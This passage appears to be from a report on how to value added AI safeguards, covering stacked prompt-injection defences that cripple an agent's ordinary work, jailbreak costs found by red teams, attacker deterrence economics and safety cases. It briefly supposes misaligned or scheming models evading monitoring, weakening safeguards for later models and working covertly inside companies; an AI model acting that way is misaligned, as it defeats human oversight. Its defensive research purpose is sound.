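The high rate of refusals hints at a drawback missing from the models in earlier sections, which rest on the assumption that a new layer never harms the existing ones. In *Defense Composer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption for defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides hostile instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email.

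The study tested 66 setups built from 13 published defences, ranging from no defence to stacks of four. Each setup went through 40 ordinary tasks and 240 tasks with an attack, in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging systems. With no defences, the agent completed 80% of the ordinary tasks, and 13.3% of the attacks succeeded.

One stack of four defences stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 5% of ordinary tasks. Another stack combined two defences, one that marks where outside content begins and ends and one that limits which tools the agent can use. With that pair, the agent completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks and 0.4% of attacks (one in 240) got through. About 3.5% would have got through if each defence had cut attack success by the same proportion as it did alone.

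The four-defence stack was safe partly because the agent had almost stopped working. In the 240 attacked tasks, it never sent a message, changed a file or altered its surroundings in any other way. A developer could get the same protection more easily by switching the agent off, since an agent that does nothing can't carry out an attacker's instructions.

The larger stack lost its advantage when the researchers wrote new attacks with full knowledge of each stack. The pair and the four-defence stack each let through 8 of 100 attacks. Against an undefended agent, the attacks written for the pair succeeded 18% of the time and those written for the four-defence stack 14%, so each stack did stop some attacks. But the two extra defences added no measurable protection over the pair, despite a near-total loss of function.

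Chen and colleagues tested every combination of the four defences, so we can work out what each contributes. The marker adds symbols to outside text to show that it is untrusted. The first cleaner neutralises suspicious text, the second removes text that looks like a command, and the action checker compares each proposed action with the user's request. The table gives the change in percentage points when each defence is added first, when it is added last, and on average over all 24 orders (its Shapley value).

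| Defence | Fall in attack success: first / last / average | Fall in ordinary tasks completed: first / last / average |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 10.8 / 0 / 4.3 | 12.5 / 17.5 / 17.1 |
| First cleaner | 4.2 / 0.4 / 1.1 | 7.5 / 5.0 / 4.6 |
| Action checker | 12.5 / 2.5 / 6.6 | 22.5 / 47.5 / 24.6 |
| Second cleaner | 4.6 / 0.4 / 1.3 | 7.5 / 52.5 / 28.8 |

The second cleaner looks reasonable as a first defence. It stops about a third of the successful attacks, and three fewer tasks out of 40 are completed. When it is added as the last of four defences, it stops one more attack in 240, and 21 fewer tasks out of 40 are completed. The benefit shrinks as defences accumulate, as the earlier models predict, but the number of lost tasks grows sevenfold.

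If each defence removed the same proportion of completed tasks as it does alone, the full stack would still complete about 40% of them. The gap between 40% and the measured 5% is the damage the defences do to each other. Three of the researchers compared the records of the 38 failed tasks with runs of smaller stacks. They put 30 of the failures down to interactions between defences and only six to a single defence. (Two were unclear.)

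The interactions were mostly mundane, and in these three examples each defence worked as intended on the input it received. In one task, the marker added its symbols to a file's identification number, so the agent requested a file that didn't exist. In another, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. The second cleaner would have left such a short text alone, but the marker's symbols made it longer, and the cleaner deleted "Help" as if it were a command. The action checker once blocked a message to the correct channel because it hadn't received the membership lists that showed why the channel was correct.

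Such faults can be repaired without weakening any defence. Chen and colleagues changed the four-defence stack so that cleaned text kept a record of where it came from. Task completion rose from 5% to 35%, close to the 40% expected from each defence's separate effect on completion, and still none of the attacks in the original set succeeded. Removing the second cleaner would have raised completion further. With only the other three defences, the agent completed 57.5% of tasks and one attack succeeded.

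The researchers also turned their repairs into 11 general rules, such as keeping the user's original request available to every defence and never altering identification numbers. An AI coding agent then applied the rules to six pairs of defences that the researchers hadn't used to write them. Average task completion rose from 67% to 100%. Without the rules, the same agent reached 85% and damaged one pair that had worked perfectly. The test used only eight ordinary tasks per pair, and no attack had succeeded even before the repairs, so it provides little evidence about security.

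The size of the damage also depends on the model. The 5% comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. With the same four defences, two other models completed 47.5% and 50% of ordinary tasks, against roughly 80% with no defences. That is still a large drop, and both models did better with the pair, but the fall to 5% may be specific to how Gemini 2.5 Flash handles altered text.

### Stacks that cost little

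Layers don't always interfere with each other. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences for an agent's long-term memory on ordinary conversations with no attacks in them. Neither the single defences nor the full stack caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. The stack increased the amount of text the models processed by 4.5%, the sum of the 1.5% and 3% that two of the defences added alone. The other two never acted, so they had little chance to interfere.

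A defence that screens memories before the agent uses them withheld at least one memory on 15% of the questions. A blind audit of 50 withheld memories found good reason to withhold only two. Accuracy alone would have hidden this side effect because the agent usually answered just as well without the memories, though it might do worse on harder questions.

Bhowmik's experience also shows how easily a test can mismeasure a defence's effect on accuracy. In an earlier version of the study, Bhowmik attributed a 4.4-point loss of accuracy to the screening defence, but 2.9 points of that came from running the defended and undefended agents on different models. When Bhowmik first combined the four defences, a programming error made the screening defence fail on every question. The error caused a visible crash, so Bhowmik could fix it before the reported runs. If the defence had failed silently, it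 would have appeared to cause no loss of accuracy.

Developers can also arrange layers so that an extra one saves money. In the stacks described so far, any layer can block an attempt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a cheap first check reads every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate second check, which is the only one that can refuse. A harmful request therefore gets through if *either* check misses it. Two independent checks that each miss 10% would together miss 19%, compared with 1% if either could block the request. The first check therefore has to be very sensitive, which is acceptable because a false alarm there only sends the conversation to the second check.

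In one version, the first check passed on about a tenth of the conversations to the second. This and other engineering improvements cut computation to less than a fifth of what a single large classifier used, and testers found serious weaknesses at a similar rate. The final version uses a probe as the first check, and a probe and a separate classifier as the second. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe seems to pick up signals that the classifier doesn't, much as Yang's rules caught actions that the judges missed. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier one.

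### Putting a price on the next layer

An evaluation should first count the harmful cases that the new layer catches and every other layer misses. The layer's own miss rate doesn't give this number, as the cloud rules show. In Yang's full stack of one rule layer and four judges, with referrals counted as misses, only two of the 560 dangerous actions got past every layer. Removing the rule layer would let through 17 more. Removing any one judge would let through at most two more, and for one judge, none.

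If layers only read an action and classify it, a developer can count these cases from the records, provided every layer runs on every case, including those another layer has already blocked. If a layer changes the text, the tools or the way the model answers, the developer has to run the stack with and without that layer instead. If the attacker is adaptive, the developer should also let the attack adapt to each version of the stack separately. Otherwise, the layer gets credit for stopping attacks that the attacker would have changed.

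The second thing to measure is the useful work lost, on the same ordinary tasks with and without the layer. A developer can then compare the two. Let a be the share of tasks that contain an attack, H the harm from a successful attack, and V the value of a completed task. The layer is worth adding if

a × H × (fall in attack success) > V × (fall in tasks completed) + running cost

Chen and colleagues' pair of defences lowers attack success by 12.9 percentage points and task completion by 2.5 points. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, and we ignore running costs, the pair is worth having if a successful attack does more than about 190 times as much harm as a completed task does good. The threshold is 250 times for attacks written specifically for the pair, which reduced their success rate from 18% to 8%. For adding the second cleaner to the other three defences, it is 126,000 times.

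If a successful attack could be a catastrophe, even that threshold might be met, and the decision would then depend on differences in attack success too small for the tests to measure. Even if all 240 attempts were independent, seeing no successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%, so that result can't be statistically distinguished from one success. But the loss of 21 ordinary tasks out of 40 is far too large to be chance. For the last layer in a strong stack, we therefore often know the loss of ordinary work much better than the gain in safety.

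## What has a fix bought if testers still get through?

Red-team testers often get through an AI system's safeguards, even when the developer has added more since the last exercise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A universal jailbreak is a way to make a model help with a range of requests it should refuse. But AISI's experts took 10 minutes to find and apply a working attack on one system, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later.

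### The cost of the cheapest attack

A developer can therefore judge a fix by how many more hours, dollars or attempts the easiest working attack takes afterwards. As with Schneier's safe, the next easiest attack limits the gain. If the easiest attack takes 10 hours, closing that route adds two hours when the next easiest takes 12, and 90 hours when it takes 100.

Extra hours reduce the risk only if some attackers can't or won't spend them. Let S(h) be the share of attackers prepared to spend at least h hours. If there are N attackers, raising the cost from h₁ to h₂ stops

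N × [S(h₁) − S(h₂)]

Suppose there are 1,000 attackers and S(h) = 1/h, so a tenth of them would spend at least 10 hours and a hundredth would spend at least 100.

| Cost before the fix | Cost after the fix | Hours added | Attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 12 hours | 2 | 17 |
| 10 hours | 100 hours | 90 | 90 |
| 100 hours | 190 hours | 90 | 5 |

The second and third fixes add the same number of hours, but the third stops far fewer people because only ten could still attack. Those ten may be the most dangerous, so stopping five of them could be worth more than stopping 90 amateurs. The hours a fix adds are easier to measure than how many hours different attackers can spend. These are hours of expert time, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

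### When attacking stops paying

An attacker who wants money doesn't have a fixed budget, but keeps going as long as another attempt is worth its cost. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, model this with four quantities:

- G is the attacker's gain from a success.
- c is the cost of one attempt.
- s is the chance that one attempt succeeds.
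- y is the number of attempts.

The attacker chooses y to maximise

expected profit = G × [1 − (1 − s)^y] − c × y

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of y independent attempts succeeds. The attacker makes no attempts at all if s is at or below the deterrence threshold:

s = 1 − e^(−c/G)

When an attempt costs little compared with the prize, this is very close to c/G. A first attempt brings in s × G on average and costs c, so it isn't worth making if s is below c/G.

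Suppose the prize is $100,000 and an attempt costs $100, which puts the threshold just under 0.1%.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts the attacker makes | Attacker's spending | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 | $1,200 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 44 | $4,400 | 99% |
| 1% | 230 | $23,000 | 90% |
| 0.27% | 368 | $36,800 | 63% |
| 0.2% | 347 | $34,700 | 50% |
| Just under 0.1% | 0 | $0 | 0% |

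Cutting the success rate from 40% to 1% is a fortyfold improvement, but it lowers the chance of a breach by only about 10 percentage points. Cutting the rate from 0.2% to just under 0.1% removes the remaining 50 points. Early fixes can therefore look like failures even though later ones depend on them. The number of attempts also rises before it falls, so an increase in attacks after a fix doesn't necessarily mean the fix made things worse.

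Ebel and Mitra call the defender's cost of reaching the threshold the "Price of Deterrence". They show that a defender's best plan is always to pay this price in full, to pay for a partial improvement, or to spend nothing, and that a small change in the system's initial weakness can switch the best plan from one to another. Paying in full makes most sense when a breach would cost the defender far more than it would earn the attacker, as a catastrophic AI failure probably would. (Varian's contest between attacker and defender also has a point at which the attacker gives up.)

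With several routes, the developer has to get every one below the threshold, which may not require closing them all. In the four-route example, suppose each attempt costs a fifth of the prize. The attacker's best plan is to try route A twice, which succeeds 64% of the time. If the developer closes A, the attacker's best plan is to try B twice, and the risk falls to 51%. Closing B as well lowers the risk to zero, because attempts on C and D succeed only 10% and 5% of the time, too rarely to be worth making. But if an attempt cost only 4% of the prize, both C and D would be worth attacking.

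The model fits thieves better than people who want to cause harm for its own sake, whose G may be so high that no practical safeguard deters them. Real attackers also learn from failure, so their chance of success may rise with each attempt.

### What testers have measured

AISI's 10 minutes and seven hours are both times to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. An attack counted only if it reliably drew out forbidden answers. The faster attack used a publicly known weakness, while the slower one required the testers to develop something new. AISI cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them.

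Testers' access also affects how many hours they need. In one set of biosecurity tests, OpenAI gave AISI models with some guardrails removed and safeguard prototypes, and let AISI have some protections switched off. An outsider without this help would probably need longer.

More figures come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and from two documents published that September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). All the figures concern help with cyberattacks.

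| Tester | System and access | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, interim result | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | Harmful answers, then whole multi-step tasks | Single answers within a few hours; some steps of longer tasks after about two more days; no reliable completion of whole tasks |
| Public bounty hunters | Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards; no automated access | A jailbreak for one task or for most tasks | Two for single tasks and none universal, in about 100,000 attempts |
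| Anthropic's automated attacker | Successive models with their safeguards; up to 400 turns per run | Completing a short cyberattack task | 73% on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8, 5% on Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Fable 5.1, in isolated test tasks | A working exploit for a known flaw | None from Fable 5.1 alone, in 74 hours and over 6,500 requests |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra | The model fails to refuse a jailbreak request | 41%, then 8.5% |

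The two comparisons across models show large improvements. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 2.4 attempts per success against GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 against Astra. The true gap may be smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from attacker models told to beat earlier GPT models, which gives a newer model an advantage.

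OpenAI also ran a stricter test, with attackers who adjust to the model's answers. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed, which is much harder than doing well on average. For example, if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time.

The results from different testers aren't directly comparable. AISI warns against comparing its times for Fable 5 with those for other models, because it had little time and was still adapting its methods to long tasks. The bounty hunters mostly attacked Opus 4.8, whose safeguards were similar but not identical to Fable 5's. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself produced no successful jailbreak, but it received only 2,000 submissions.

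People can also disagree about what counts as success. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have broken its safeguards, but Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions on Fable 5.1, the testers ended up with a working exploit, but only with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that such models could do about as well on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 gave the testers little they couldn't have got elsewhere.

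Fixed tests can make safeguards look stronger than they are. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who found that defences that seemed robust against a fixed set of attacks failed once attackers adapted to them. They also cite McKenzie and colleagues, who found that an attacker could defeat a whole pipeline of safeguards.

An attacker may also be able to use a different company's model. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break, even for the same kind of request. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. If a poorly defended model is good enough for the attacker's purpose, making a well-defended one take 90 more hours to break provides very little protection.

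### When does added cost stop helping?

An attack that takes a long time to find can be quick to use once someone shares it. Suppose a fix means that finding an attack takes 100 hours, and only ten of the 1,000 attackers in the earlier example will spend that long. If one of the ten publishes a universal jailbreak that takes 10 minutes to use, the other 990 can use it too. The risk then depends on whether anyone able to find an attack will share it, and hardly at all on how long the others would spend looking for one.

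Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. On the last measure, a public technique gets the highest score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

Making an attack hard to find helps less once someone shares it, but developers can recover some of the benefit by blocking the attack quickly. The benefit therefore depends partly on how long a published attack keeps working. OpenAI retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and keeps a response team on call at all hours. Developers can't block attacks this way on open-weight models, because they don't control the copies that people download and run themselves.

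Automation reduces the cost of each attempt, which lowers the deterrence threshold. In the $100,000 example, a success rate just under 0.1% deters everyone when an attempt costs $100. If an attempt costs $1, the attacker makes about 4,600 attempts and gets through 99% of the time. The developer would have to cut the success rate by another factor of 100 to deter that attacker.

Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 attempts in the public bounty took around 1,000 hours, or about 500 hours for each of the two successes. At $100 an hour, that is $50,000 per success. If software could make the same attempts for a hundredth of the price, each success would cost $500. Anthropic lists the lack of automated access as a limitation of the bounty. Two successes are too few for a precise estimate, and both involved simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses.

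AISI announced in February 2026 that it had developed an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers also use automated attackers to find weaknesses before release, much as AI now helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws. But automation doesn't necessarily make every part of an attack easier. If failed attempts lead to bans, and a new account requires proof of identity, an attacker who can generate prompts for free still has to obtain new accounts.

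Patient attackers are harder to deter. Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Needing several days may discourage a casual criminal, but an intelligence agency can easily spend that long.

Extra time helps against a patient attacker if the defender can use it to notice the attack. Suppose monitoring has a 1% chance of catching and stopping an attack each hour. A 10-hour attack then finishes undetected 90% of the time, a 12-hour attack 89% and a 100-hour attack 37%. Lengthening the attack from 10 hours to 100 lowers the risk by more than half, even if the attacker has unlimited money, but it wouldn't lower the risk at all without monitoring.

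This matters especially for AI control. The testers' figures concern people misusing a model, but an AI system acting on its own pays no wages and may work inside a company for months. The risk of getting caught may therefore be its main deterrent.

Delay can also benefit society. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious people being able to use it in practice. During that time, governments and companies can strengthen other protections. The buffer shrinks as open-weight models catch up, because people can cheaply remove those models' safeguards. In 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Adding 90 hours to the time it takes to attack a closed model is therefore most useful in the first few months after its release, before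 an attacker can download a model with similar skills.

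## How should a safety case count the routes that stay open?

Developers can use a safety case to connect measurements, such as how long testers need to get past a safeguard, to the decision about whether to release a system. Such measurements don't settle that decision on their own. To build the case, developers start with one broad claim about safety and divide it into narrower claims that they can test.

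Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through a hypothetical case for an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. In simplified form, the argument is:

```
The assistant does not raise the risk of harm of type X above the limit T, because

   1. pathway Y is the only route by which it could do so
   AND
   2. with the safeguards in place, the risk by pathway Y stays below T
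   AND
   3. the safeguards will stay in place
```

Nearly all the effort goes into supporting the second claim. A red team measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates the yearly risk by comparing that time with how long novices would be willing to spend. Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens when a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. In their example, the risk takes three months to reach the limit, so a developer that responds within one month stays under it.

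The first claim rests only on experts' assessment of the model's capability tests. If the experts have overlooked another route, the conclusion can be false even if everything the developer says about pathway Y is correct. Clymer and colleagues add that the method is harder to apply when there are many routes to harm, because the red team needs test requests that represent them all. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or similar to harmless ones. If people can't get the model to help with those, they probably can't get it to help with the rest.

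*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case about cyberattacks, which claims that the system wouldn't help attackers with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Together the two claims cover every route by definition, since every attack is either conventional or novel. But the second claim has to cover everything that nobody has thought of, which makes it very hard to support.

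### Routes missing from the list

A developer can also try to rule out many routes at once by finding something they all require. Google DeepMind did this in a public safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it matched the most skilled people at covert action and understood its own situation well enough. Tests suggested that the model fell short on these abilities. If the argument is right, DeepMind doesn't need a complete list of routes, because all of them are closed.

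*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers, each working about a day a week for three months, looked for routes that avoid this requirement. They point to two accidents in which a single faulty change got through ordinary checks. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

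Neither accident required any skill at covert action, so both weaken DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. They don't show that a misaligned model would find such an opening. The Knight Capital loss is also below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion or 100 deaths.

The reviewers also pointed out that a model might weaken a company's safeguards without causing severe harm itself, and that a later model might exploit the weakness. A safety case for either model alone could miss this. They were also unsure whether DeepMind's case covered harm from honest mistakes, or from people misusing a model that was itself scheming. If a company writes separate safety cases for misuse and misalignment, both may omit a route that combines the two.

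Analysts sometimes leave routes out on purpose. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of cyberattack, far too many to study in detail. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) then modelled nine scenarios, favouring historically common attacks and dropping those that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others, or unlikely to benefit much from AI. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

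Adding up the risks of nine such scenarios doesn't give the total risk, because each one stands for many similar attacks. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend working out how each scenario relates to the wider category it represents, then adjusting the limit to match. For example, if a scenario accounts for a tenth of the risk in its category, a limit of 1% for the category becomes 0.1% for the scenario.

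Risk analysts can also include a "leak" term, an allowance for causes that the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. That is reasonable in an early research model, but in a safety case it amounts to claiming that there are no unlisted routes.

One rough way to choose the allowance for unlisted routes is to look at past failures. If two of a company's last ten serious failures came by routes that weren't on its list at the time, unlisted routes caused a quarter as many failures as listed ones. Adding a quarter to the listed total would then be a sensible starting point. However, ten failures are too few for a precise figure, and catastrophic failures may come by different routes from ordinary ones.

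The list also needs updating after each fix. Companies can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a developer that adds safeguards because a risk is unacceptable must repeat the assessment, starting with identifying the risks. It can reuse earlier work that still applies, but it can't measure only the repaired route and assume that nothing else has changed.

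### A limit of 1%

Suppose a developer won't release a system if the chance of a catastrophe is more than 1% a year. It knows of three routes, E, F and G, with yearly risks of 0.9%, 0.6% and 0.3%. If the routes are independent, these small chances roughly add up, so the total is about 1.8%.

Every route is under 1% by itself, so a developer that checked them one at a time would release the system. This could happen in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's rule that a model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of a list of threat scenarios. Such a rule doesn't limit the combined risk from several scenarios that each fall just short. A limit stated only in words has a similar weakness. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes safety cases meant to show that misuse risk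 is "tolerably low", but it's hard to tell whether three small risks add up to more than that.

The next table shows the total after different fixes, first for the known routes alone and then with an allowance of 0.2% for unknown routes.

| Routes closed | Known routes only | With the 0.2% allowance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8%, fails | 2.0%, fails |
| E | 0.9%, passes | 1.1%, fails |
| F | 1.2%, fails | 1.4%, fails |
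| G | 1.5%, fails | 1.7%, fails |
| F and G | 0.9%, passes | 1.1%, fails |
| E and G | 0.6%, passes | 0.8%, passes |

Closing F removes two-thirds as much risk as closing E, but only closing E lets the developer release the system. With the allowance, closing E alone is no longer enough, but closing both E and G is, although G is the least dangerous of the three.

A fix therefore has a risk value, which is the amount by which it lowers the total risk, and a decision value, which depends on whether it changes what the developer may do. The risk value changes smoothly as the fix improves, but the decision value jumps when the total risk reaches the limit. Without the allowance, cutting the risk on E from 0.9% to 0.11% leaves a total of 1.01%, which fails. Cutting it by another 0.01 points brings the total to exactly 1%, which passes, even though the first cut removed 79 times as much risk.

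The jump gives developers a reason to understate their risk estimates when the total is close to the limit, so a safety case should report the margin as well as the result. The result also depends on the choice of model. If all three figures describe the same well-informed attacker, who would use only one route, the weakest-link model gives a total of 0.9%, and the system passes without any route being closed. Under the additive model, closing E works only if few attackers move to another route, because the total stays above 1% if the displacement rate is above 0.11.

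*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives a more realistic example of how much the two values can differ. On its central estimates, public access to a highly capable hacking model would have to fall to about 1.5% of its full level to keep the expected added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies about $67 billion of added harm a year with full public access. Reducing access by 90% would remove about $60 billion of that, but the remaining $6.7 billion would still be far over the limit. Going from 10% to 1.5% would remove only another $5.7 billion, but the model would then pass. The paper presents these figures as illustrative, and they depend on untested assumptions about access.

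The same paper notes that it adds up expected harm over a year, while California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, uses a figure of $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A hundred attacks in a year that each cause $20 million in damage add up to $2 billion, though each is far below the single-incident figure. A safety case needs to state whether its limit is per incident or per year before it adds up the routes.

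### Doubt about the argument itself

A developer may calculate a risk of 0.9% and still be unsure whether the calculation is right. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose record shows that such predictions are right 95% of the time. The 95% describes confidence in the forecasting, which is separate from the forecast itself.

High confidence is hard to achieve when many claims must all be true. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case, which had seven components. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is 0.952. A full safety case has many more components.

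Doubt about the argument can also push the risk over the limit. Suppose the developer is 95% confident in the calculation that gives 0.9%, and thinks that the risk would be 5% if the calculation were wrong. The overall risk is then

0.95 × 0.9% + 0.05 × 5% = 1.1%

The system fails, although it would pass on the calculation alone. In effect, the developer has to count a mistake in the argument as one more route to failure.

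A natural response is to support the same claim with a second argument. Engineers did this for the software that helps protect the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculated how much a second argument adds. They define

- a, the chance that the claim is false even though the evidence supports it and the argument's assumptions are true
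- p, the chance that one argument's assumptions are false
- r, the chance that both arguments' assumptions are false.

If the claim is treated as false whenever no argument has true assumptions, the doubt that remains is at most

```
One argument:    a(1 − p) + p
Two arguments:   a(1 − r) + r
```

With a and p both at 10%, one argument gives 81% confidence. The benefit of adding another depends on r:

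| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two arguments |
|---|---|
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 81% |

In the last row, the second argument adds nothing. The formula is cautious because it gives two sound arguments no more weight than one, so confidence can never exceed 90%. If two sound arguments made the claim certain and their assumptions were independent, confidence would be 97.2%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be unrealistically optimistic.

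They also doubt that the assumptions will usually be independent. Discovering that one assumption is false suggests that the engineers don't understand the system well, which makes the other less believable. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't help with an attack because it scores badly on relevant tests, and also because expert testers couldn't get useful help from it. Both arguments assume that the model showed its full ability, so both may fail if it didn't. An argument that the model has no access to the necessary equipment would rest on a different assumption and probably add more confidence.

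Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, later analysed an idealised example in more detail. In one plausible case, adding a second argument cut the doubt to a third of what it had been. In others, a second argument that seemed entirely supportive reduced overall confidence. They did not say how often this happens with real experts and systems.

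Shared doubts have the opposite effect on claims that all have to be true: they raise confidence in the conclusion. In the seven-component example, confidence is about 95% if the doubts are independent. If all seven components depend on the same possible mistake, they are either all true or all false, and confidence is 99.3%. The developer therefore needs to know which claims are alternatives, so that one is enough, and which must all be true.

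### When a safer system gets more use

A safety case can also go out of date because people use the system more. If a fix cuts the risk per use by 30% and use then doubles, the total risk is

0.7 × 2 = 1.4 times what it was

The risk has risen by 40%, even though each use is safer. Any growth in use above 43% cancels the benefit.

Whether the fix caused the rise depends on why use grew. If use would have doubled anyway, the risk would have doubled without the fix, so the fix still removed 30% of that doubled risk. If the developer expanded access only because the fix made the system seem safe enough, the fix caused the extra risk. This is a form of risk compensation, in which people respond to better protection by taking more risks.

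The best-known evidence comes from road safety, and it is mixed. *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) concluded that offsetting effects, including riskier driving, had cancelled almost all the benefit of the safety devices that American law required in cars. Some of the data suggested that deaths fell among people in cars but rose among pedestrians. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing seat belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that it led to more careless driving. The later study is better evidence on seat belts because it used data on how many people actually wore them.

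These studies are about how carefully people drive. With AI, the amount of use may matter more, and developers often add safeguards so that they can allow more of it. OpenAI, for example, restored limited access to its long-running model after adding a monitor. Comparing the risk per use before and after such a fix ignores that there would have been much less use without it. The developer should compare adding the safeguard and restoring access with keeping access closed, and include the benefits of the extra use.

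Staff may also become less careful. Suppose a human reviewer misses 20% of dangerous code changes, and a new monitor independently misses 30%. Together they miss 6%. If the reviewer starts to rely on the monitor and now misses 60%, together they miss 18%, hardly better than the 20% the reviewer originally missed alone. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case list over-reliance on AI as one way safeguards could weaken, but they didn't measure how often it happens.

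A fix can also deter some attackers, although Clymer and colleagues leave this out by assuming a fixed number of attempts each year. A developer may have to guess the size of this effect at first, but it can record how much people use the system after a fix and update the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* similarly argues for managing risk throughout a system's life.

### Working out the value of a fix

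The following procedure brings these points together:

1. **List the routes.** State what the list leaves out, ask an outside group to make its own list, and add an allowance for routes that neither group found.
2. **Choose a model for each group of routes.** Use the additive model for accidents and for attackers who can try several routes. If trying one route rules out the others and the attacker knows which is easiest, use the weakest-link model. Then combine the groups.
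3. **Estimate displacement and correlation.** Give a range for how many failures would move to other routes, and for how often the layers on each route miss the same cases.
4. **Calculate the risk with and without the fix.** Do this for the fix alone and for each package of fixes that the developer could afford. Include any change in how much people use the system.
5. **Report the range.** Show where it lies in relation to the limit, and which uncertain estimate affects the result most.

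Murray and colleagues use a "CHOICE" gate instead of an OR gate when picking one option rules out the others. For example, an attacker who fears exposure might be able to use only one way of removing stolen data.

We can apply the procedure to routes E, F and G. Suppose the additive model fits, the allowance for unknown routes is 0.2%, and the displacement rate is between 0 and 0.3. The risk on G is between 0.3% and 0.5%, because its layers may miss some of the same cases. The best case in the table uses the lower end of both ranges, and the worst case uses the upper end.

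| Routes closed | Fall in risk: best / worst case | Risk left: best / worst case | Under the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.90 / 0.63 points | 1.10% / 1.57% | No |
| E and G | 1.20 / 0.98 points | 0.80% / 1.22% | Only in some cases |
| E and F | 1.50 / 1.05 points | 0.50% / 1.15% | Only in some cases |
| E, F and G | 1.80 / 1.40 points | 0.20% / 0.80% | Yes |

Closing E lowers the risk by 0.63 to 0.9 percentage points, whether or not the developer closes anything else. Closing E alone has a decision value of zero, but every package in the table that can pass includes it. A developer who reported only the decision value would wrongly conclude that closing E was useless, and one who reported only the risk value might think it was enough.

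With E and F closed, the system passes even with the higher estimate for G, as long as the displacement rate is no more than 0.2. The developer could therefore test how readily attackers move to other routes before closing G. If the rate turned out to be 0.1, the remaining risk would be at most 0.85%, and closing G would not be necessary to meet the limit.
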